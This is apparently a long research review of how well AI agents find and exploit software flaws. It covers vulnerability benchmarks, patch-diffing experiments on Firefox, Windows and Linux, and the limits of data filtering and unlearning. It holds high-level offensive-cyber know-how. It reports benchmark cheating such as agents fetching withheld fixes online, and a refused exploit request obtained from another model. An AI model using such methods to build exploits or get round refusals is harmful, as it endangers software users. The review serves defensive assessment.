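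A newer model, GPT-4o, had mixed results on a related task. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained it on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots and then showed it sample answers from one of them. It could name the chatbot that always answers in German but did poorly on the other two. Showing it answers full of words that begin with vowels made it less likely to name the chatbot that answers that way.

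Some models fail at much simpler combinations. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models with 8 billion parameters three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for a birth year that required combining both kinds of fact. No model reliably beat guessing. Earlier work described in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that one reason for such failures is that a model may correctly retrieve the fact linking the two steps but not use it.

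Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do far better when the facts are in the prompt. In a harmless control task from *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), they correctly recombined pieces scattered through a long text 95–100% of the time in almost all settings. An agent that searches for flaws usually works in a similar way, since it can open the relevant files, take notes and return to them. Failures by models that had to combine facts internally are therefore probably weak evidence of what such an agent can do.

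None of these experiments shows whether a model can rediscover something that nobody has ever told it. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes a stricter test, which is to remove a known result from a model, along with everything that implies it, and see whether the model can derive it again from permitted premises. The paper reports no experiment. Another approach is to train a model only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931, and *GPT-1905* is a smaller model whose training text stops just before Einstein published special relativity. If a model with that earlier cutoff derived the theory, memory would be an unlikely explanation.

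### Removing knowledge from the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model stays ignorant of a subject when its developers remove that subject from the training data. They chose a group of biology topics with both beneficial and harmful uses, and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text.

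The filter first searched each document for terms from a list and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the data. The stricter version removed all the rest. A looser version, used in the last phase of training, passed the flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which removed only those that were about the unwanted topics. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

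The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. On the removed topics, they scored no better than chance when they judged each answer separately. They did somewhat better when they saw all the answers together, perhaps because multiple-choice questions contain clues unrelated to the subject.

The filtered models' ignorance of the removed topics was also fairly durable. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models further on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text on those topics, over 10,000 steps, the filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. They acknowledge that this is not much retraining in absolute terms. An attacker might find it harder to get good text on a dangerous subject than to get the computing power to train on it.

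But the filtered models could still use information in the prompt. They did well when O'Brien and colleagues asked 1,000 questions and supplied a passage containing the answer to each. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a topic, largely prevented the models from using these passages. No combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text.

More recent methods make relearning even harder. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words about medicine instead of whole documents. An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the training compute to match their largest filtered model on medical text, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. The effect grew with model size, although the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi (2026),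 in *DETER*, filtered medical text and also trained a model to do badly on it. To reach an unfiltered model's performance, this model needed over 20 times as much medical text as one that had only been filtered.

A filter has to recognise the unwanted text, which is difficult at this scale. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) discusses an alternative that concentrates the unwanted knowledge in one part of the model, which developers can then delete. It cites a method of this kind that worked even when developers had identified only half of the harmful samples. However, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that even a perfect filter only makes the model independent of the removed documents. The remaining safe text may still teach the model a good deal about the unwanted task.

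Unlearning, which removes knowledge from a model after training, has a similar problem. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes how a model can rebuild an erased fact from related facts it keeps. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six methods on three models and found that supposedly forgotten facts leaked through questions that take several steps to answer, and were often easy to recover.

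### Three routes to an unlisted exploit

An agent can get the information it needs for an exploit in three ways, and filtering directly affects only one of them.

| Route | Example | What would close it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge stored in the model | The model knows from training that programs like Quillpost often forget to check the length of a name | Filtering or unlearning |
| Text retrieved during the task | The agent finds a revealing commit or an old bug report | Cutting off the web and the project's history |
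| Direct examination of the target | The agent reads Quillpost's code, or runs it and sees it crash | Keeping the program away from the agent |

The third route is almost impossible to close for open-source software, since anyone can download it. The second is hard to close for an open-weight model, because its users decide which tools and documents it gets.

O'Brien and colleagues partly answer the concern about the second route, in which someone looks up the dangerous text and gives it to a model. They argue that this person could have read the text themselves, so the model may not add much. This is less reassuring for software, because a person who finds an advisory may still need days of skilled work to turn it into an exploit, and an agent can do some of that work.

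Even the first route may be much harder to close for software than for biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that come from a small share of documents. A filter could plausibly remove descriptions of particular exploits. But finding a missing length check mostly requires understanding how programs use memory, and programmers need the same understanding to fix one. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, notes that many cyber capabilities also help defenders. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien treats it as an open question how well a filter could remove offensive cyber knowledge without harming ordinary software engineering. Anthropic, which has run its own filtering experiment, says much the same about dual-use information in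 general.

### Attempts to remove cyber knowledge

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), an unlearning study, trained a model to do badly on questions about offensive security while continuing to answer general computing questions. Its performance fell greatly on the security questions and changed little on the rest. But these questions test recall, and an agent that has forgotten a fact about a type of flaw may still be able to find such a flaw by reading code.

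*UNBIND* (2026), which comes closer to programming, presents a method that stops a model from reproducing particular pieces of code. It reduced the overlap with the unwanted code by 97% to 99%. Afterward, the model solved at most two fewer problems in one set of programming problems and at most six fewer in another. Several of the 14 other methods compared also suppressed the code, but they did much more damage to the model's programming ability. These results are encouraging for removing a known exploit from a model's memory, but they don't show that developers can remove its ability to write a new one.

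It is also unclear how much knowledge these methods remove. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) finds that the usual tests check a model's outputs, while attacks on unlearned models show that the knowledge is still in their parameters. According to *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025), a reasoning model can omit the unwanted information from its final answer but still reveal it in its written reasoning.

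At least one major developer has tried to weaken these abilities in a commercial model. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, says the company experimented during training with ways to selectively reduce the model's cyber capabilities. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) judged the model more capable overall than its predecessor but about equal to it in cyber tasks. That would fit a partial success, but it is hard to say how much the experiments contributed without a normally trained version of the same model for comparison.

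### Why testing matters so much

The biggest difference between Swanson's problem and an attacker's is that the attacker can check guesses much more easily. Nobody could run 1,024 clinical trials before getting to fish oil, but an agent with a copy of Quillpost can try that many documents in an afternoon and use crashes to identify which guesses are worth pursuing.

Testing can make up for quite unreliable reasoning. Suppose an exploit depends on three inferences, and an agent gets each one right 56% of the time, as often as GPT-3.5 named the hidden city. If it can't test anything, it gets all three right only 18% of the time. If it can test each inference and try up to five times, it gets all three right 95% of the time. The 95% figure is too optimistic because it assumes that the tries are independent, and a model that has misunderstood something will often misunderstand it again. Even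 so, if a filter made each inference somewhat less reliable, the agent might only need a few more tries.

Testing helps less when a flaw has no obvious symptom. If Quillpost lets one employee print another's confidential documents, nothing crashes. To recognize the flaw, the agent has to know who should have access, which may not be written anywhere in the code.

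## Experiments that vary how much an agent is told about a flaw

An agent that can test its guesses still has to choose which ones to try, and the description in a catalogue entry narrows the choice a lot. Researchers measure how much the description helps an agent by giving it the same vulnerable program with and without the description and comparing the two success rates.

A small difference between an agent's success rates with and without a description of the flaw can mean either that the agent is too weak to use the description or that it is strong enough to find the flaw itself. The success rate without the description distinguishes the two cases, and it is also the figure that matters most for unlisted flaws.

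### With and without the catalogue description

The best-known result is from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024), which tested an agent on copies of open-source software with 15 known flaws, mostly in web applications. ("One-day" is another name for N-day.) The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4 and had a web browser, a command line and a search engine. It exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts when given their descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none, even with the descriptions.

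Without the description, GPT-4 correctly identified 5 of the 15 flaws but exploited only one of those five. So the description seems to have helped even after the agent had found the flaw, perhaps by indicating how an attacker could reach it. The average number of actions the agent took with and without the description differed by only 14%, which Fang and colleagues attribute partly to the limited amount of text GPT-4 could handle at once.

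*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison on 40 flaws in free web applications, all rated critical. An agent could attack the running application in any of eight ways, such as logging in as the administrator or reading a protected database table, and a program on the server checked whether it had succeeded. With GPT-4o and five attempts, the best success rates were 13% without the description and 25% with it. These figures are uncertain because the paper's introduction gives the 13% for runs with the description, and *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the original results as 10% without it and 12.5% with it. Depending on which figures are right, the description led to between one and about five more successes.

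One of the three agents, a general-purpose one called AutoGPT, did better without the description. Zhu and colleagues read its logs and found that it sometimes exploited an easier flaw than the listed one when it had no description. In a payroll program, for example, the CVE entry described a flaw on one page, but AutoGPT got in through a different flaw in the login form. The grader accepted any successful attack, so the score without a description measures whether an agent can break into a program known to be vulnerable. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw the agent used, but a maintainer judging whether an embargoed flaw will stay secret needs to know how often agents find that one.

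Fan and colleagues ran newer tests on a corrected version of CVE-Bench, with four open-weight models and up to 16 attempts per flaw. They compared a simple agent with CyberEvolver, which diagnoses each failure and rewrites its own instructions and tools before trying again.

| Model | Simple agent, no description | Simple agent, description | Self-revising agent, no description | Self-revising agent, description |
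| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.0% | 27.5% | 25.0% | 32.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 20.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 17.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.0% | 27.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Average | 16.9% | 30.6% | 30.6% | 37.5% |

Giving the simple agent a description of the flaw nearly doubled its average success rate, but self-revision without a description raised it by just as much. Once an agent could revise itself, the description added only about 7 percentage points. Without the description, giving the simple agent 16 attempts instead of 4 raised its success rate by at most 0.6 points, as we would expect if it kept repeating the same misunderstandings.

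The strongest models do much better. Fan and colleagues' collection of past results includes a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, without either the description or the source code. This figure comes from the model's system card, which is OpenAI's safety report on it. It isn't comparable with the scores in the table because it covers only 34 of the 40 flaws and used the first version of the benchmark, which had faulty graders. Still, a description could add at most 10 points to that score, so the best agents of early 2026 may have had little need of the catalogue for critical flaws in open-source web applications.

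### Hints short of a full description

Other experiments add information in steps. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 flaws in 188 projects, collected from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously runs fuzzers on open-source software. The agent must produce a proof of concept that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the fixed one. The table shows the four levels of information and what each would mean for Quillpost.

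| Level | What the agent gets | For Quillpost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The source code | The code of the version before the fix |
| 1 | Also a short description of the flaw | "The program does not check the length of document names" |
| 2 | Also a record of where the program crashed | The function and line that copy the name |
| 3 | Also the fix and the fixed code | The new line that rejects long names |

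GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws at level 0, 9.4% at level 1, and a much larger share at levels 2 and 3. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) considers level 1 the most realistic because the higher levels give away part of the solution. But level 3 is realistic for an attacker who can read a published fix.

The level 0 score probably understates how many flaws an agent can find, because an agent that finds a different flaw from the one on record fails the task. The level 1 descriptions are probably more helpful than typical CVE entries. GPT-4.1 wrote them from the developers' commit messages, and the researchers dropped any flaw whose message didn't give its rough location and cause.

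In 2025, the best agent reached 22% at level 1 of CyberGym, and newer models have scored far higher. By May 2026, researchers building a follow-on benchmark were using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write triggering inputs for flaws that lacked them, because the model had done so well on CyberGym.

In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents an amount of information between levels 0 and 1, on much harder targets. They used 344 flaws in the Linux kernel and in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, the parts of those browsers that run programs embedded in web pages. They told the agent which source files to examine, what type of flaw to look for and what kind of error to expect, but not what the mistake in the code was. With 90 minutes per flaw, GPT-5.5 triggered 58% of the flaws (77% of those in the kernel and 46% of those in the browsers). GLM-5, the best of the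 three open-weight models, triggered 13 of the 344, or about 4%.

Issuers sometimes keep a CVE entry vague to avoid helping attackers. GPT-5.5's results suggest that vagueness offers little protection if the entry still reveals the type of flaw and the part of the code it is in. It isn't clear which of the two hints helps more. The design of *AgentCyberRange* (2026) could separate their effects for websites, since it first names the vulnerable pages and then adds the type of flaw on each.

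### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Two benchmarks published in May 2026 give the agent a known flaw and test whether it can get from triggering the flaw to controlling the program.

The first experiment, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), is the successor to CyberGym. It used 898 flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. To succeed, it had to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have and use them to read a secret value that changed with each run. An AI judge then read the record of the attempt to check that the exploit used the given flaw. Each agent had one two-hour attempt, with the AI developers' safeguards against misuse and the software's standard defences turned off. The researchers then repeated the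 successful tasks with the software's defences turned on.

| Model | Exploits using the given flaw | Exploits using any flaw | Given flaw, defences enabled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

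Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not publicly available at the time, exploited 17% of the given flaws. This is a low estimate of what it could do. An unknown number of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. When the researchers extended the time limit to six hours, Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits at the end. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged the flaw unexploitable.

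The second column of numbers is more relevant to unlisted exploits than the first, because it shows how often an agent gained control through a flaw other than the one it had been given. GPT-5.5 did so 90 times and Mythos Preview 69 times. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the given one. More rarely, it decided that the given flaw was a dead end and searched the rest of the program. The software versions were old, however, and Wang and colleagues point out that the agents may already have known about some of the other flaws.

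Turning a flaw into a working exploit can take a lot of work, as one case shows. GPT-5.4 received a V8 flaw reported in October 2025, after its training data ended. In the normal version of V8, the supplied input caused only a harmless error message. The agent worked out the underlying mistake, found a way to read memory it shouldn't have had access to, and eventually ran its own code. It failed to do so when the researchers enabled the defences.

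Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, left V8's defences on throughout. They gave agents the description and the fix for each of 41 flaws, but no triggering input, and a budget of 300 turns. Instead of a single pass or fail, they tested for 16 capabilities in five tiers:

1. reaching the faulty code
2. triggering the flaw
3. controlling some memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such flaws
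4. reading or changing memory outside the sandbox
5. taking over the program and running any code the attacker chooses

Automatic checks with fresh random values measured the higher tiers, so an agent couldn't pass by claiming success or reusing an old answer.

The eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes, but only one of them, GPT-5.5, got past the sandbox, and only on one flaw. Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code on 18 of the 41 flaws. Anthropic's own report, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), gives 21 of 41 when it includes runs with prompts that encouraged the model to use its full budget. In spring 2026, almost no public model could turn a crash into control of well-defended software, but Mythos Preview could on some flaws. Cheng and colleagues expected models this capable to become widely available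 within 6 to 12 months.

One of these exploits is fairly good evidence that Mythos Preview inferred its technique rather than recalled it. According to Lee, there was no public information about the technique. Lee had discussed it privately with the author of an earlier exploit, but they had dismissed it as too complex. Existing public exploits for the flaw worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time.

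Cheng and colleagues also ran a test in which the model had to find the flaw as well as exploit it. The test used SCONE-bench, a set of smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that can hold money. The model tries to steal the funds in a simulation. The 12 contracts in the updated version all had real exploits reported after 1 January 2026, the latest training cutoff of any tested model. Mythos Preview had eight attempts at each contract and succeeded on all 12, stealing a simulated $35 million.

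### Answers the agent may already have

If the flaws were in a model's training data, both scores would be inflated, but probably the score without a description more, because a model that can recall a flaw doesn't need to search for it. The experiment would then understate how much a catalogue entry helps with a new flaw.

Memorization can't explain most of the early results. Of the 15 flaws that Fang and colleagues used, 11 were past GPT-4's training cutoff, and the agent exploited 9 of those when given descriptions. In *CyberGym*, Wang and colleagues compared four models on flaws from before and after each model's cutoff and found no statistically significant difference. GPT-4.1 scored 9.7% on older flaws and 5.6% on newer ones, while the other three did slightly better on newer ones. But each model had only 4 to 11 successes on newer flaws, so the comparison could have missed a moderate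 effect.

The same experiment included 142 newer flaws that GPT-4.1 could not have memorized. The model triggered 5 of them from the source code alone and 8 when it was also given the description.

These checks do not apply to current models. CVE-Bench's flaws date from May and June 2024 and CyberGym's newest from April 2025, so a model trained on text up to January 2026 could have seen the fixes for all of them. This may partly explain GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 90%. SCONE-bench avoids the problem by using only recent flaws, and ZeroDayBench, another 2026 benchmark, also aims to test agents on flaws they haven't seen.

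An agent with internet access can look up the answer. In early runs of SEC-bench Pro, agents found the exact fixes that Lee and colleagues had withheld, and one downloaded an original triggering input. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 kernel flaws in those runs and 106 after the researchers cut off the network, although they also tightened the grading. The agent in the 2024 experiment had a search engine, so some of its 87% may also have come from published write-ups. Real attackers can search the web too, so such scores may be realistic for listed flaws, but they are weak evidence about unlisted ones.

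### Grading errors

CVE-Bench's original graders sometimes credited agents with attacks that hadn't worked. One grader counted an attack on a database as successful if a certain command appeared in the log, even if the database had never run it. Another was meant to check whether the agent had made the application contact an outside server, but it also passed agents that contacted the server themselves. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an audit of tests for AI agents, reports that applying its checklist reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%. Fan and colleagues later fixed a third error. In tasks involving WordPress, a program for running websites, the grader could count WordPress's own setup as the agent's attack.

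Stricter graders reject some correct results. On SEC-bench Pro's 103 V8 flaws, manual review found that GPT-5.5 had succeeded on 49. A rule that counts any crash of the vulnerable version would have given it 58, and a stricter rule that also requires the fixed version to finish cleanly would have given it only 18. Across all agents, the stricter rule rejected 204 of 464 correct results, often because the fixed version still stopped with a harmless error or a related crash. CyberGym's rule is similar but more lenient, since it only requires that the fixed version not crash with a memory error or similar fault. It probably rejects fewer correct results, but its scores may still be somewhat too low.

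Lee and colleagues instead used an AI judge that compared how the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions responded. About 99% of the successes it credited were correct, and it missed about 3% of the real ones. Results also depended on the privileges the agent's program had during the test. When the researchers reran 73 of GPT-5.5's earlier kernel successes as an ordinary user rather than an administrator, 49 no longer worked, so those 49 would not have helped an attacker who didn't yet control the machine.

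Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, the second-best model on ExploitGym, may be slightly exaggerated. Two AI judges graded most models' results, and people settled disagreements, but a Claude judge alone graded Anthropic's runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. When checked against 58 human verdicts, that judge was wrong twice, both times accepting an exploit that used the wrong flaw. Mythos Preview also had instructions that the other models lacked. These differences are unlikely to account for the whole lead.

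### Small and selected sets of flaws

The 7% success rate in the 2024 experiment is one flaw out of 15, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 32%. The interval for the 87% success rate with the description runs from about 60% to 98%. The description clearly helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. ExploitBench covers more flaws, but all 41 are in a single piece of software.

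Most of these tests use open-source software because researchers favour flaws that are easy to reproduce. CyberGym covers only flaws that automatic checks can detect as a crash, mainly memory errors in C and C++ programs, and ExploitGym mostly uses the same kind. Results on these flaws are weak evidence about the Quillpost flaw, which lets one employee print another's documents, and about software whose code is private.

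An agent given no description of the flaw is still told that the program is vulnerable, so it has good reason to keep looking and never has to decide that a program is safe. An agent searching real software would spend much of its time on code with nothing to find, and someone would have to check each false alarm. A success rate of 58% or 90% on programs with known flaws can't be converted into the number of unlisted flaws the same agent would find in a thousand randomly chosen programs.

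## Experiments that start from a published security fix

A published fix gives an attacker more information than most catalogue entries do. The fixed version of Quillpost contains one new line, which rejects document names longer than 64 characters. Anyone who compares it with the old version can see where the mistake was, what it was and roughly what input would trigger it, without an advisory or Ana's crashing document. Security researchers call this patch diffing. It also works on software whose source code is private, because customers receive both the old program and the repaired one.

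An exploit can therefore exist before anyone publishes one, and an attacker who has one has good reason to keep it secret. Patch diffing used to be slow, specialised work, which gave users some protection. Anthropic's June 2026 study, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), cites the WannaCry worm, which spread through Windows computers 59 days after Microsoft's fix. It also cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

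For open-source software, the fix is often public before the release that contains it. The Firefox fixes in Anthropic's study, most of them from Firefox 148, appeared in the public code a median of 19 days before they reached users in a release. Mozilla (2026) announced the CVE entries for Firefox 148 on 24 February, the day of its release. During the gap, the flaws were visible in commits but had no public catalogue entry.

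### From a Firefox code change to an exploit

Xiao and colleagues took 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, 15 from Firefox 148 and 3 from Firefox 149. They gave each model the code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and one copy of the engine from before the fix and one from after. Both copies reported memory errors as soon as they happened. The researchers removed the maintainer's test for the flaw from the code change and withheld the advisory, the original reporter's triggering input and the private bug ticket. The models had no internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, all the flaws became public after the models' training data ended.

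Each model had three trials per flaw, each limited to three million tokens. An input counted as a proof of concept only if it crashed the old engine but not the fixed one. For each flaw it triggered, the model then had three more trials to turn its fastest proof of concept into an exploit. To pass, the exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript cannot normally reach, and it had to work only on the old engine.

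Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws and exploited eight. It produced its first crash in about 12 minutes, its first exploit in just under an hour, and all eight exploits in roughly 12 hours. Among Anthropic's public models, Opus 4.8 triggered 11 flaws and exploited two, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited one each. Opus 4.5 triggered two and exploited neither.

These times somewhat understate how long the models usually take, because they count only the fastest of the three trials at each stage. An attacker could match them only by running several trials in parallel. But Mythos Preview depended less on luck than the other models. In 50 trials per flaw, it triggered 7 of the 18 flaws every time, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

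None of the eight exploits would have been enough to take over a computer through Firefox. The researchers tested the engine as a stand-alone program, but in the browser it runs inside a process with restricted access to the rest of the machine. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that an attacker who controls that process needs a second flaw to escape it.

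### Windows without the source code

For Windows, Xiao and colleagues gave the models what an attacker could obtain on the day of a release, including the old and new program files, Microsoft's public list of function names and addresses, and its advisory, which names the type of flaw. The models also received an approximate reconstruction of the old source code and a list of the changed functions, both produced by standard software.

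The 21 flaws were all in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and each could let a program with few privileges gain more. They dated from January and February 2026, after every tested model's knowledge cutoff. The agent could write programs and run them on a virtual machine with the vulnerable version of Windows. To check a result, the researchers recompiled the agent's program and ran it on a fresh machine as an ordinary user. A proof of concept had to crash Windows, and an exploit had to gain the privileges of SYSTEM, an account with full control. A language model then reran the successes and looked for cheating, such as replacing the command that reports who is logged in.

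| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox flaws triggered, of 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox flaws exploited | 8 | 2 |
| Windows flaws triggered, of 21 | 18 | 15 |
| Windows flaws exploited | 8 | 0 |

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each triggered 13 of the Windows flaws, but Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit any. The models differed much less at causing crashes than at turning them into exploits. Opus 4.8 came close in several trials, where it read and changed kernel memory but couldn't combine these steps into a complete exploit.

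The 18 Windows crashes cost about $2,200 in model usage fees, or $120 each, and the eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation* reports that all eight were finished within 18 hours, and OKdiario's *Más de 1.100 fallos en un solo parche de Windows* (2026) gives a time of 17.8 hours, read from the study's graph. Axios says the slowest exploit took 5.7 hours, but this is probably the time of the last crash, since Xiao and colleagues say all 18 crashes were produced within six hours.

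An earlier experiment with compiled programs, *Patch2Vuln* (David and Gervais, 2026), had much weaker results. It gave GPT-5.5 the old and new files from 20 Ubuntu Linux security updates, without advisories. The agent located the repaired function in 10 and correctly identified the type of mistake in 11, but it never caused a crash. The setup probably explains much of the difference. In six cases, the software that compared the files or ranked the changes had dropped the relevant function before the model received anything. The agent also had to choose its tests from a short list, while Anthropic's agents could write their own programs.

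By November 2026, researchers were using agents to read Windows patches as a routine step in other work. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) describes an agent that traces each changed part of an update to the flaw it fixes, in order to build a dated set of test cases.

### A larger test on the Linux kernel

The best evidence from outside Anthropic comes from *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested an AI agent on 100 Linux kernel flaws. All the flaws were known to be exploitable because they came from a Google reward programme in which researchers demonstrate working exploits. The agent received only the fix and the kernel source code from just before the fix. It could run and debug the vulnerable kernel but couldn't search the internet.

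OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max triggered 56 of the flaws in one run and 52 in a second. Retrying the failed cases brought the total to 64, and further attempts added none. The average attempt cost $4 and took 19 minutes, and every successful attempt in the first run finished within 34 minutes. The agent's task didn't include turning these crashes into exploits.

On a different set of kernel flaws, the agent triggered 57 of 85, taking 17 minutes on average when it succeeded. The best earlier system, a conventional fuzzer that aims its inputs at the repaired code, triggered 42 of 100 and took nearly 12 hours on average when it succeeded. The two success rates are only roughly comparable because the 85 flaws were the subset of those 100 that Pu and colleagues could rebuild.

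Memorization probably doesn't explain the results. In the main set, the agent triggered 59% of flaws fixed before the model's knowledge cutoff and 52% of those fixed after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The kind of flaw mattered more. The agent triggered 64% of ordinary flaws but only 29% of race conditions, in which two operations have to overlap at the right moment.

Pu and colleagues also examined 13 flaws that the agent never triggered in any setting. It had misunderstood the underlying mistake in eight of them. For example, one fix mentioned one type of object in the kernel's memory. The flaw damaged a related type that neither the code change nor its description named, so the agent pursued the wrong object in every attempt.

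When Pu and colleagues removed the commit messages and left only the code changes, the agent's successes fell from 56 to 39. Vague messages may therefore offer some protection, but not enough for maintainers to rely on. The experiment may also overstate the danger of silent fixes, because the agent was given changes already identified as security fixes and didn't have to pick them out from the kernel's other changes.

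### Comparing exploit times with patch times

Xiao and colleagues ran their Firefox experiment months after the fixes, but they compared the results with the real release dates. For the flaw that Mythos Preview exploited first, users waited 18 days for the fixed version of Firefox. Someone with the model could have had an exploit for the stand-alone engine within the first hour of that wait.

For Windows, the patch gap begins when Microsoft releases the repaired files. The study's reference point is Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates in organisations. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a fleet, and devices face a forced restart only on day 11. Eight exploits completed within 18 hours would have been ready more than six days before the patch reached that 90% mark and about ten days before the forced restart.

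Xiao and colleagues go further and say that the exploits would have existed before any of the devices received the patch. This depends on how a company configures the service. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft gives admins one policy to manage Windows patches* (2026), administrators can choose a delay of 0 to 30 days, so some devices could get the patch immediately.

Many companies are slower than the Autopatch schedule. OKdiario reports that Microsoft looked at a sample of companies in August 2026 and found that fewer than half of devices had the month's patch after two weeks, and about a quarter still lacked it after four.

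Suppose a company has 1,000 computers. After two weeks, 500 are still unpatched, and that number falls steadily to 250 by the end of week four. We can measure the company's exposure in computer-days, counting one for each day a computer stays unpatched after an exploit exists.

| Exploit ready after | Patching speed | Exposure in the first four weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | As in the sample | 5,250 computer-days |
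| 1 day | As in the sample | About 14,800 computer-days |
| 1 day | Steady, finished on day 3 | About 670 computer-days |

A faster exploit nearly triples the company's exposure if nothing else changes. But patching everything within three days reduces the exposure by about 95%, even though the exploit still comes first. Companies can't realistically install every patch before an exploit is possible, but patching quickly greatly reduces the number of computers it would work on.

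### What an attacker would still need

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who has an exploit still has to find vulnerable targets, get the exploit onto them and avoid detection. The Windows exploits only work for someone who can already run a program on the computer, perhaps after tricking an employee into opening a file.

An attacker also has to decide which fixes are worth the effort. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* counts 1,102 Windows flaws in Microsoft's October 2026 release. If the $15,700 covered attempts on all 21 flaws, each attempt cost about $750, and trying every Windows flaw in that release would cost more than $800,000. An attacker would more likely choose a few dozen, which a criminal group could afford.

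Anthropic turned off its misuse safeguards for the experiments, so its public models might refuse to write the same exploits for customers. A refusal from one model may not help much when others are available, at least for simpler flaws. Willison (2026) reports that the website of Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of the programming language OCaml, received probes for a flaw about ten minutes after the fix became public. According to tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, Anthropic's Fable refused when Madhavapeddy tried to write an exploit for the flaw, but DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote one in under a minute from a vague description. The flaw, which let outsiders read files on a web server, was far easier to exploit than a memory error in a kernel.

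A skilled person can also do the parts of the work that a model can't do alone. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who used a language model to build an exploit in half an hour from published fixes for React, a popular tool for making websites.

### Releasing fixes sooner

Open-source projects can shorten the time between a fix appearing in public code and its release. Meehan (2026), in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*, explains that Mozilla used to schedule a major release every four weeks with one smaller release in between, and some finished fixes waited weeks. Since Firefox 151, Mozilla has scheduled a smaller release in each of the three weeks between major releases, though it can skip one.

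With weekly releases, a fix that becomes ready at a random time waits three and a half days on average. That is much less than 18 days, but about seven times as long as Mythos Preview took to produce its eight Firefox exploits. it-daily's *Mozilla Accelerates Firefox Release Cycle to Two Weeks* reports that Mozilla planned to halve the interval between major releases from September 2026, initially as a trial. Kumari's *Why your devices may get more security updates* reports that Google has made the same change for Chrome, and that Apple now releases some security fixes before the iOS update that would have contained them.

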